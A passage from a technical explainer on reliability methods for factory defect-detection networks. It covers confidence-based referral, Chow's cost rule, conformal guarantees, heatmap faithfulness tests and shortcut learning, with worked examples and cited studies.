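|---|---|---|
| Risk when accepting all images | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Risk when accepting the most confident 80% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
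| Coverage at 5% risk | 64.2% | 67.6% |

Referring the least confident fifth of the images to a person roughly halves the error rate among the rest. Using the ensemble adds a smaller gain and takes three times the computation. Temperature scaling raised the single network's coverage at 5% risk by only 0.05 percentage points.

A factory that counts defective parts per million produced needs generalized risk, the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong, rather than the error rate among accepted images. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses this measure. For the single network at 80% coverage, generalized risk is 0.8 × 9.8%, or 7.8%. Both measures normally count a false alarm and a miss as one error each, so a factory should draw the curve for misses alone or weight the errors by cost.

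Softmax confidence has been the standard baseline for catching errors since Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016, and recent comparisons show that it is still hard to beat on familiar data. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a popular alternative. They altered each image slightly in six ways, such as rotating or blurring it, and counted how often the predicted label changed. In 201 evaluations, this consistency score was worse than confidence at catching errors on unaltered data in every family of networks. For one family, pretrained convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 5.7 percentage points lower and it took 8 to 15 times the computation.

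Their explanation is that a small alteration can change the label only if the winning logit's lead is small, and the confidence already reflects that lead. Consistency helped when the confidence was misleading. When attackers had altered images to fool the network, consistency distinguished them from clean images with an AUROC of 83%, against 37% for confidence, which is worse than guessing.

Another method uses the network's internal features to measure how far an image lies from typical examples of its predicted class. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Confidence reached an AUROC of 92.3%, and distance only 82.2%. Combining them with entropy in one score gave 88.1%, so adding distance made the result worse than confidence alone. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, got a better result by removing the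 main directions of variation from the feature space before measuring distance. Those directions mostly separate the classes, and confidence already captures them. Combined with confidence, their score matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unusual images, though the gains were small where confidence already worked well.

Ensembles follow a similar pattern. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, an ensemble of three networks was only slightly better than a single network on familiar data. When the researchers corrupted the images, disagreement among the three networks rose, but the single network's confidence did not fall to match. None of these comparisons used factory images, so they can help in choosing what to try on a production line but not in predicting how well it will work there.

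### When to refer a part

Let p be the probability that a part is defective. Passing the part has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Referring it costs one review, if the inspector always gets it right. The factory should therefore refer a part instead of passing it when

p × cost of a miss > cost of a review

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the factory should refer every part with a defect probability above 0.1%. Passing parts at 95% confidence allows a defect probability of up to 5%, which is right only if a miss costs 20 times as much as a review. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, passing a part with a 4% defect probability costs as much as 40 reviews on average.

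In the KolektorSDD2 test, VGG16 passed 891 parts with a confidence of at least 0.95, and 17 of these (1.9%) were defective. That is within the 5% allowed at that threshold, but 19 times the 0.1% limit for a factory with a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to scrapping. If wrongly scrapping a good part costs as much as 20 reviews, the factory should scrap a part without review only when its defect probability is above 95%. Inspectors would then review every part with a probability between 0.1% and 95%.

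Inspectors also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of the defects referred to them, a review prevents only 80% of the expected loss, so the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If they tend to overlook the same faint scratches that the network finds hard, the threshold rises further. A factory whose inspectors can check only 100 parts a day has to refer the 100 most doubtful ones, even if reviewing more would lower the expected cost.

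Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities at very low values, where the usual checks are weakest. Suppose a network gives many parts a defect probability of 0.1%, but 0.5% of them are defective. Passing them costs five times as much as the factory expects, yet the error adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the ECE. Finding it by inspection takes thousands of parts, since 3,000 would contain about 15 defects instead of 3. Before applying the rule, engineers must also use Bayes' theorem to correct the probabilities if they calibrated the network on a set with a higher defect rate than production, such as KolektorSDD2, where 11% of parts are defective. If one production part in a thousand is defective, an uncorrected probability of 11% becomes 0.1%.

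Poor calibration can cause many unnecessary reviews, even when referral catches every error. The system in *RobustDefect-LLM* refers all images with a confidence below 0.90, a threshold that would suit an error that costs ten times as much as a review. It sent 237 of the 270 images (87.8%) to people and caught both of the network's errors, at 118 reviews per error. Both errors had a confidence below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews. The developers could only know this afterwards, and two errors are too few to justify lowering the threshold. The 33 images that the system handled alone contained no errors, but by the zero-failure rule the true error rate for such images could still be as high as 8.7%.

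*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) builds the costs into the referral rule. In its experiments on synthetic data, referring a fairly small fraction of cases reduced the expected cost of errors. The paper also applies the method to real reports about medical devices.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction bounds an error rate without assuming that the network's probabilities are accurate, because it uses only the order of the scores. To limit misses, a factory can proceed as follows:

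1. Set aside n defective parts that played no role in training or selecting the network.
2. Run the network on them and sort their defect scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and compute k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.
4. Flag every new part whose score is at or above the k-th lowest score in the list.

The chance that the rule misses a new defective part is then at most k ÷ (n + 1).

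Suppose a factory has 110 calibration defects and sets k to 1, so that it flags every part scoring at or above the lowest of them. The rule misses a new defect only if it scores lower than all 110. If the new defect and the 110 calibration defects are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 111 ranks, and its chance of ranking lowest is 1/111, or 0.9%. Ties can only lower the chance of a miss, because the rule also flags a part whose score equals the threshold. If one part in a thousand is defective, about nine defective parts per million parts inspected would get through.

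The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the limit on missed defects holds for a bad one too. But with a bad network, the lowest-scoring defect may score below most good parts, and the factory would then have to flag nearly everything for review to stay within that limit.

With n calibration defects, the lowest possible bound on the miss rate is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 0.1% requires at least 999 defects. With fewer, the only rule that guarantees this rate is to flag every part.

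A factory can limit false alarms in the same way, by comparing each new part with good ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses a p-value, the share of good parts, counting the new one, that look at least as unusual as the new part. If the line flags a part whenever its p-value is at most 5%, a good part has at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

The general method produces a set of labels instead of one threshold. Engineers try each possible label on the new part and keep those that fit about as well as the true labels fitted the calibration parts. If the set contains only "good", the line passes the part. If it contains both labels, an inspector decides. The standard guarantee is that the set contains the true label for at least a chosen share of parts, such as 99%. This guarantee is almost useless in inspection. If one part in a thousand is defective, a program that always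 answers "good" meets it. The factory therefore has to calibrate separately on good and defective parts.

### Industrial tests of these methods

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* tested a related kind of threshold with three anomaly detectors on images of real production defects from three optical systems. It set each threshold from 150 good parts, aiming for at most 10% false alarms with 95% confidence. On other good parts, the average false-alarm rate was between 4.8% and 6.8% for each of the nine detector and optical system combinations.

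Limiting false alarms did not ensure that the detectors caught defects. On one optical system, the best detector had an AUROC of 97.4%, which is the chance that it scores a random defective part higher than a random good one. At the chosen threshold, it caught only 70.7% of the small point defects. This was the average over three random selections of good parts for building and calibrating the detector, with individual results from 45.5% to 87.9%. The worst combination of detector and optical system had a recall of 8.9%.

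Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis*, use conformal prediction to decide when to stop scanning a semiconductor wafer. Their system scans one patch at a time. After each patch, a network estimates which defect types are present, and the system computes a conformal set for each type. It stops when every set contains exactly one answer, "present" or "absent". On a public dataset of wafers with up to four defect types, the system cut scanning time by about 40% and reached 98.4% accuracy.

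However, the system no longer has an exact conformal guarantee, so the 98.4% is a good test result without a mathematical bound. The researchers explain that they first compute provisional thresholds from full scans, then use these to stop scans on other calibration wafers, and compute the final thresholds from the scores at those stopping points. The final thresholds stop new scans at different points, so the calibration scores and the new scores come from different procedures. This breaks the exchangeability that the proof requires.

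Conformal methods can also limit the share of a defect's area that a network misses. Shen and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees*, did this for steel. With a target of at most 10%, their system missed between 8.2% and 9.1% of defective pixels on average. They also claim a guarantee on the share of pixels marked as defective that are sound, but their proof looks wrong. It requires an error that never increases as the system marks more pixels, and this share usually increases.

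For numerical predictions, conformal methods produce an interval. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that intervals with a 10% error level detected out-of-control batches more than 40 times as well as single predicted values did. Some of this gain is to be expected, because an interval is more likely than a single value to cross a control limit, whether the batch is good or bad.

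### What the guarantee averages over

The bound of 1/111 is an average over all the sets of 110 defects that the factory might have collected. It has only one such set. If its lowest-scoring defect happens to score unusually high, the threshold is too high, so the rule flags too few parts and the true miss rate is above 0.9%. This happens in about 37% of cases. To have 95% confidence in the threshold it has actually set, the factory can claim only a miss rate of at most 2.7%, the same limit that the zero-failure rule gives for 110 defects. The stronger claim takes about three times as many defects:

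| Miss rate | Defects needed for the conformal average | Defects needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The anomaly-detection study made the stronger kind of claim about false alarms, but with 150 good parts it could not guarantee a rate below 1.98%. A guarantee with 95% confidence can still fail, and on images of magnetic tiles, one of the study's six thresholds produced 12.3% false alarms against a target of 10%.

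The guarantee is also an average over defect types. Suppose one defect in eleven is a crack and the others are scratches. If the rule never misses a scratch, it could miss 9.9% of cracks and still keep the overall miss rate at 1/111. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026), a study from Grenoble and the tyre maker Michelin, measured this effect on medical images of polyps. The target was to miss at most 10% of the polyp area on average. The standard method missed 8.3% overall but 24.9% in the worst size group, according to the study's results table (the text gives 31.9%). It failed to meet the target for the two groups of larger polyps, which together made up 30% of the images.

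A factory can calibrate each defect type separately, but with only ten examples of cracks, the bound for cracks can be no lower than 1/11. A 1% bound needs at least 99 examples. Combes and colleagues tried separate calibration on street scenes, where some groups had few examples, and the marked regions averaged about 50 times the true area. They propose a compromise that limits a weighted average of the loss across groups, with more weight on rare but serious cases. On the polyps, this reduced the worst group's loss to 11.7%, still above the target. It also enlarged the marked regions, because the weighting makes the method more conservative everywhere.

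No version of the conformal guarantee gives the probability that a particular part is defective. The guarantee describes how often the conformal rule fails over many defects, so it is the same for a part with an obvious crack as for a part with a clean surface. Chow's rule still needs a probability for each part.

Choosing the best of several thresholds requires a further correction. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and raised the confidence level for each so that all the bounds would hold together with 95% confidence. This correction increases the number of accepted images, all without an error, needed to support an error rate of at most 5% from 59 for a single rule to 171. Using 1,000 calibration images, the best score supported the 5% claim while accepting 84.8% of test images, of which 2.05% were wrong. With 250 images, the distance score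 could not support the claim at any threshold.

### Guarantees when production changes

Exchangeability fails if new defects differ from the calibration defects, and calibrated probabilities also tend to become less accurate when conditions change. But if defects become more or less frequent and look the same as before, a threshold set on defective parts alone keeps its bound, because the bound limits the share of defective parts that get through. The number that get through still rises with the number of defects.

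Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, adjusts for a change in the mix of images. It weights each calibration part by how common such images are now divided by how common they were before. Suppose 100 of the 110 calibration defects are on light castings and 10 are on dark ones, but half of all new defects are on dark castings. Each calibration defect on a dark casting gets a weight of 5.5 and each one on a light casting gets 0.55, for a total of 110. If the lowest-scoring defect is on a dark casting, it has about 5% of the total weight, so the bound on the miss rate rises from 0.9% to about 5%.

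The method assumes that the factory knows these weights, or can estimate them well, and that the correct label for an image has not changed. It also needs calibration examples of everything that now occurs. If the factory starts making red castings but has no examples of defective red castings in its calibration set, weighting cannot make up for the missing examples.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. Instead, it adjusts the error level it aims for after every part:

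α_next = α_now + γ × (target − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the last decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is a small step size. Each error makes the rule stricter, and each correct decision relaxes it a little. After T decisions, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most about 1 ÷ (γT), whatever happened on the line.

The method assumes that the factory learns after every decision whether the part was good. This is nearly true for false alarms, because inspectors check the flagged parts and almost all the others are good. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, about 9,600 good parts are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate within one percentage point of the target, which takes about a day on a line that makes 10,000 parts a day.

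Misses are much harder, because nobody examines the parts the network passes unless the factory audits them. Even if audits caught every miss, guaranteeing a miss rate within 0.1 percentage points of a 1% target would take 100,000 defects at the same step size, or 27 years at ten defects a day. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole period. A line could miss every defect for a morning and then bring the average back to target by flagging far too many parts for weeks, but customers would already have the defective parts from that morning.

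## What a heatmap explains, and how to test whether it is faithful

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an image led to a model's prediction, which a confidence score doesn't do. It gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to the prediction. But "importance" has more than one meaning, and two respectable methods can give the same pixel different scores.

### How four methods produce a heatmap

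Grad-CAM shows which regions raised the score of a chosen class. It works on convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, in which each layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a small grid showing where in the image a learned pattern, such as a thin line, occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the maps A_k from the last convolutional layer. For each map they compute the gradient of the class score, which is how fast the score rises as the map's values rise, and average it over all positions to get a weight α_k. The heatmap is

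ReLU(Σ α_k × A_k)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two maps on a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to thin lines and has a 4 in the top left cell. The second responds to smooth metal and has a 2 in both cells on the right. All other values are 0. If the weights for "defective" are 0.5 and −0.25, the heatmap has a 2 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for "good" are −0.5 and 0.25, its heatmap has 0.5 in each cell on the right. The real grid in VGG16 is also coarse, at 14 × 14. Each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, so a hairline scratch becomes a broad blob.

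The other three methods can assign importance to single pixels. A network with only two pixels, adapted from a one-pixel example by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, shows how they differ. Let x₁ be the brightness of a pixel on a scratch and x₂ the brightness of a pixel beside it, and let the defect score be

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + x₂

The score rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and then stays flat. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, it is 1.5. A black image, with both pixels at 0, scores 0.

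Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, divides up the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline x′, usually a black image. It brightens the baseline gradually into the real image and averages the gradient along the way:

importance of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the path

The gradient for x₁ is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the pixel's importance is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The importance of x₂ is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The two add up to the score of 1.5, a property called completeness. Importance also depends on the baseline. A black pixel always gets an importance of 0 against a black baseline, so a black burn mark would not show up in the heatmap.

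Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share R_j among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij ÷ Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j] × R_j

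Here x_i is the output of neuron i, or the value of pixel i in the first layer, and w_ij is the strength of its connection to neuron j. In the example, the inner neuron ReLU(1 − x₁) outputs 0, so it gets no share. The whole 1.5 goes to x₂ and none to the scratch pixel.

An engineer could also build the same function as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂. This gives the same score for every image, but LRP now assigns 1 to the scratch pixel and 0.5 to its neighbour. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this dependence on how the function is built as a basic flaw. LRP also has several variants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that adds a small constant to the denominator, because the division is unstable when the denominator is near zero, and another that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Engineers often use different variants in different layers.

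FullGrad, from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, also gives credit to the network's biases, the constants that its neurons add to their inputs. For networks built from ReLU neurons,

f = Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j × ∂f/∂b_j

In the example, x₁ gets 2 × 0 = 0, x₂ gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the constant 1 at the front of the formula gets 1.

| Method | Scratch pixel | Pixel beside it | Biases |
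|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | none |
| LRP, first wiring | 0 | 1.5 | none |
| LRP, second wiring | 1 | 0.5 | none |
| FullGrad | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row is calculated correctly and adds up to 1.5. If the scratch vanished, the score would fall by 1, which is the value integrated gradients gives that pixel. If the scratch became slightly dimmer, the score would not change, which is why FullGrad gives the pixel 0. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no heatmap can in general both account for the whole score and reflect only how the network behaves near the given image. Even a linear function of 100 pixels has 101 parameters, a weight for each pixel and one bias, while a heatmap has only 100 numbers. FullGrad avoids the problem by keeping the biases separate, but loses this advantage when it merges everything into one heatmap.

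### Which heatmaps depend on the class

Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP each explain the score of one class at a time. If a network classifies a part as good, engineers can still compute the heatmap for "defective" to see which areas of the image supported that class.

FullGrad also starts from one score, but its heatmap uses absolute values, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it. If the scores for "good" and "defective" are exact opposites, their FullGrad heatmaps are identical. Dong and colleagues treat FullGrad as marking everything except the background, and Grad-CAM as marking the evidence for one class.

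Attention Rollout applies to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute "attention" weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. The method multiplies these weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final output. This estimate isn't specific to any class.

Heatmap methods are harder to compare when only some of them produce class-specific maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared methods on breast scans and found Grad-CAM among the best. When they averaged its maps over all classes, it did worse than Attention Rollout on the same tests, so part of its lead had come from using class-specific maps.

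### Plausible and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is plausible if it marks what a person would expect, such as the scratch, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. Poolpol and colleagues take faithfulness to mean identifying all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A heatmap that marks the edge of the photograph looks wrong but may be faithful, if the network has learned to use the edge as a shortcut.

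Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found heatmaps that bore almost no relation to the defects. They trained four networks on wafer maps, which show the chips that failed on a silicon wafer, to recognise nine classes, such as a scratch, a ring at the edge or no defect pattern. For one convolutional network, ResNet18 with an attention module, Grad-CAM put almost the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the class. For another, DenseNet121, the blob was usually near the bottom. The rank correlations between heatmap and failed chips were 0.04 and 0.02 respectively. Yet both networks recognised an average of 90% of the wafers in each class, which they could hardly have done without using the pattern of failed chips, so the heatmaps were not faithful. Jia and colleagues checked for programming errors and concluded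 that the gradients Grad-CAM uses carried little information about location.

The problem with these blobs is obvious. An unfaithful heatmap that looks plausible is harder to detect, and researchers have devised several tests for it.

### Randomising the network

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned settings with random numbers and computing the heatmap again. This removes everything the network learned about the task, so a heatmap that hardly changes can't have depended on that learning. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the heatmaps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Grad-CAM passed, but some popular methods did not. Guided backpropagation heatmaps, for example, still showed the outlines of objects, much like the output of a simple edge detector.

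The test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good. A program that used the network's settings to generate a meaningless pattern would pass, because new settings would produce a new pattern. The result also depends on which settings the tester randomises. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that methods based only on gradients with respect to the input ignore the final bias, even though changing it can reverse the prediction.

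### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion test blanks out pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the heatmap, and records the network's confidence in its original output. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, called deletion AUC, and lower is better. If confidence drops from 90% to 10% over the first 5% of pixels and then stays there, the area is 0.12. If it falls steadily from 90% to 10% over all the pixels, the area is 0.50. The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better.

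Blanking out pixels produces images unlike any the network has seen, and its confidence may fall for that reason alone. In inspection this could easily mislead. A black square on a sound casting looks like a defect, so confidence in "good" may fall wherever the square is. Poolpol and colleagues measured the effect by comparing each method with deletion in random order:

| What replaces the deleted region | Random order | Grad-CAM |
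|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| The image's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Nothing (the network ignores the region) | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM was barely better than chance when squares were replaced with extreme black, but clearly better with the other two replacements, although the network and the heatmaps were the same. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better networks, but the problem with black squares probably does.

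The choice of replacement can also reverse a ranking on inspection images. Jia and colleagues ran the deletion test on wafer maps twice, once setting the deleted pixels to zero and once blurring them:

| Network and heatmap method | Set to zero | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention module, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
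| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, went from first to third. Jia and colleagues prefer zero to blurring for wafer maps, because zero is the value of the empty background, and blurring may leave enough of a small cluster for the network to recognise. That is a good argument for wafers, but not for photographs of metal or carpet, where zero means black. If every part sits in the same position under the camera, engineers could instead fill the hole with the matching pixels from a good part, which would give a more natural image, at least when they test what made the network reject a part.

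A method can also score well because it works in a similar way to the test. RISE makes its heatmap by covering random areas of the image and recording how the network's confidence changes. On the wafers, where both RISE and the test set pixels to zero, its deletion AUC was between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks, far better than the other methods. It did much worse on MVTec AD, a public set of product photographs with outlined defects, where Grad-CAM beat it on all three networks for which Jia and colleagues compared the two. RISE also needs 4,000 runs of the network per image, which is acceptable for an occasional audit but too slow for checking every part on a fast line.

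On MVTec AD, the heatmaps that matched the outlined defects best did worst in the deletion test. For Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny, the area shared by the heatmap and the defect was 24% of their combined area, against 10% to 14% for Grad-CAM on the other three networks. But its deletion AUC, 0.770, was the worst of the four networks. So neither overlap with the defect nor an inspector's opinion of the heatmap can replace a test of faithfulness.

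Other versions of the deletion test have their own problems. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the highlighted pixels from all the training images and training a new network on the result. Because the new network has been trained on images with holes, the holes no longer disrupt its output. But Srinivas and Fleuret note that it may rely on features that the original ignored, or even on the positions of the holes. They prefer to delete the least important pixels first and check that the output hardly changes. This is less misleading, but it mainly tests whether a method can identify background. And if a part has two scratches and either is enough for rejection, deleting one will not change the output, even though the network used both.

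### Stability under small changes

A heatmap is of little use to an inspector if a slight change in the image moves it elsewhere without changing the prediction. Jia and colleagues tested for this by slightly rotating, shifting or adding noise to each wafer map and scoring how similar the heatmaps were before and after, with 1 meaning no change. DenseNet121 had the highest median score, about 0.99, but the worst deletion AUC when deleted pixels were set to zero. Its heatmaps were stable partly because the highlighted blob didn't depend on where the defect was, whereas a faithful heatmap should move with the defect.

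Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn stability into a score, the Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 ÷ (1 + Δ)

Δ is the drift, the average distance between explanations before and after a small change. The index has separate versions for input noise, duplicated features, model retraining, successive moments in a time series and small shifts in the data distribution.

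The results vary greatly with the kind of data. For integrated gradients on brain-wave recordings, noise caused a drift of 0.997, which gives an index of 0.50. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the index was 0.99. The researchers warn that drift on images is not directly comparable with drift on other data. They also found that the stable heatmaps on CIFAR-10 mostly followed edges and did poorly in a deletion test.

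A useless explanation can easily get a high index. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes scores a perfect 1. In one experiment, they gave a simple model only the features that an explanation ranked highest. The model accounted for none of the variation in the target when the explanation was constant, with an index over time of 1, and for 87% when it was based on gradients, with an index of only 0.21. Their own method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect scores are little evidence of its quality. Dividing every importance value by ten also makes an explanation look more reliable if the index uses ordinary distance.

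The most relevant version for a factory is ERI-D, which covers small distribution shifts, such as those caused by a gradually ageing lamp. It measures drift as the distance between the average explanations before and after the shift. Sengupta and colleagues prove that this drift stays small under a small shift if the explanation method responds smoothly to changes in the input. Their main experiments measure the other four versions, so they don't show how well common methods do on ERI-D.

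Averaging can also hide a complete failure. Suppose half the parts have a scratch on the left and half have one on the right. Every heatmap marks the scratch under the old lamp but the opposite side under the new one. The average heatmap is the same under both lamps, so ERI-D is a perfect 1. To test whether explanations stay the same under a new lamp, engineers should photograph the same parts under both lamps and compare the heatmaps part by part.

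### Agreement between methods

Comparing two methods takes little computation and needs no altered images, but the result is hard to interpret. In the two-pixel example, integrated gradients and FullGrad give different results for the scratch because they measure different things. Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a method combining gradients with attention had the same deletion AUC (0.336), although their heatmaps looked noticeably different on scans without a lesion. Agreement between two methods does not prove that they are right either, since many methods use the same gradients and can fail together.

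No method is best on every measure. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, concludes that Grad-CAM and LRP are fast enough for near real-time use but can produce coarse heatmaps, while methods that repeatedly alter the image give more detail but require more computation. The practical course is to test a heatmap method on the factory's own network and images, with random deletion for comparison, and to test it again after retraining.

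### Finding out what the network detected

Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of the image affected the network's output. If it marks a shiny area with a scratch across it, the output may have depended on the scratch or on the shine.

In TCAV, a concept-based method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, an engineer collects images of a concept, such as oil stains, along with random images. The software finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for "defective". An engineer who suspects that the network confuses oil with cracks can test this directly, but the method won't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

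*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts with the network's components instead. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant area. A separate CLIP model converts the crops into vectors. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so a picture of a palm tree lies close to the words "palm tree". The average of the vectors describes the neuron. An engineer can then type "watermark" and get a list of the neurons that respond to watermarks. A method related to LRP measures how much each neuron contributes to a given prediction. SemanticLens also groups the neurons that match none of the expected concepts, so the engineer can inspect them by hand.

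The researchers used this to study how ResNet50v2, a standard image classifier, recognises an ox. Some of the neurons involved responded to horns and rough fur, but others responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. To test whether these background features affected the classification, the researchers generated images of them without an ox. One feature alone had little effect on the network's answers, but when an image showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the top five answers more than half the time. All 26 other classes they examined also relied partly on background or irrelevant features, such as snow for "shovel".

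Disabling the neurons that detect an irrelevant feature doesn't always stop a network from relying on it. In a network that detects skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues found neurons for rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They disabled 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, but a red tint still reduced accuracy on harmless skin marks by more than 20%, presumably because other neurons carried the same information. Retraining on images with these features added at random worked much better.

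A factory would also need a CLIP model suited to its products. For the skin images, the researchers used one trained on skin lesions. A general model may have no useful representation of a solder void, in which case the search would return poor matches.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and build models they can understand directly. Her main reason is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the network in every case, it could replace the network. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are.

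For images, one such design is the prototype network. It compares regions of a new image with stored examples and adds up the similarities, so it can show the old scratch that a new mark resembles. Because the comparison is part of the calculation, this explanation is more faithful than one added afterwards. But a deep network still computes the similarity, and it may match two regions because of glare that a person would ignore.

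The main objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues called this trade-off typical and offered Grad-CAM as a way to avoid it. An earlier method, CAM, required engineers to redesign the network, which raised VGG16's error rate on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. Rudin considers the trade-off largely a myth, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns. This argument is weaker for inspection photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

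Recent evidence is mixed. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* still reports trade-offs between interpretability and performance for prototype networks. But among ordinary convolutional networks, Dreyer and colleagues found that ResNet50v2, which was trained more extensively and is more accurate than the original ResNet50, also had neurons that were easier to understand. Training a network to keep most of its neurons inactive made them easier still to understand. The result shows that accuracy and clarity can improve together, though it doesn't refute the objection, because these networks are not interpretable by design.

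A factory can measure the loss in performance on its own parts, but small differences are hard to detect. On a test set with 110 defective parts, like that of KolektorSDD2, a difference of three percentage points in recall is about three parts, which could easily be due to chance.

The vial inspection machine that Ferrari and colleagues built is only partly interpretable. It scores each patch separately, so engineers can see exactly which patch caused a rejection without relying on a heatmap method that might be wrong. They still have to work out why the network reconstructed that patch badly.

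## Correct predictions made for the wrong reasons

In the early 1900s a German horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him and explained in 1907 how he did it. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them relax.

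Hans used a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers in testing but has no lasting link to the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how machine-learning researchers adopted his name for models that do the same. An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal a shortcut that is also present in the test images, just as asking Hans more questions while he could see the questioner would not have revealed his.

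### A source tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier of an older design than deep networks. It recognised horses very well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. Its LRP heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the evidence for "horse" weakened greatly, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they directly show the tag's effect on the output.

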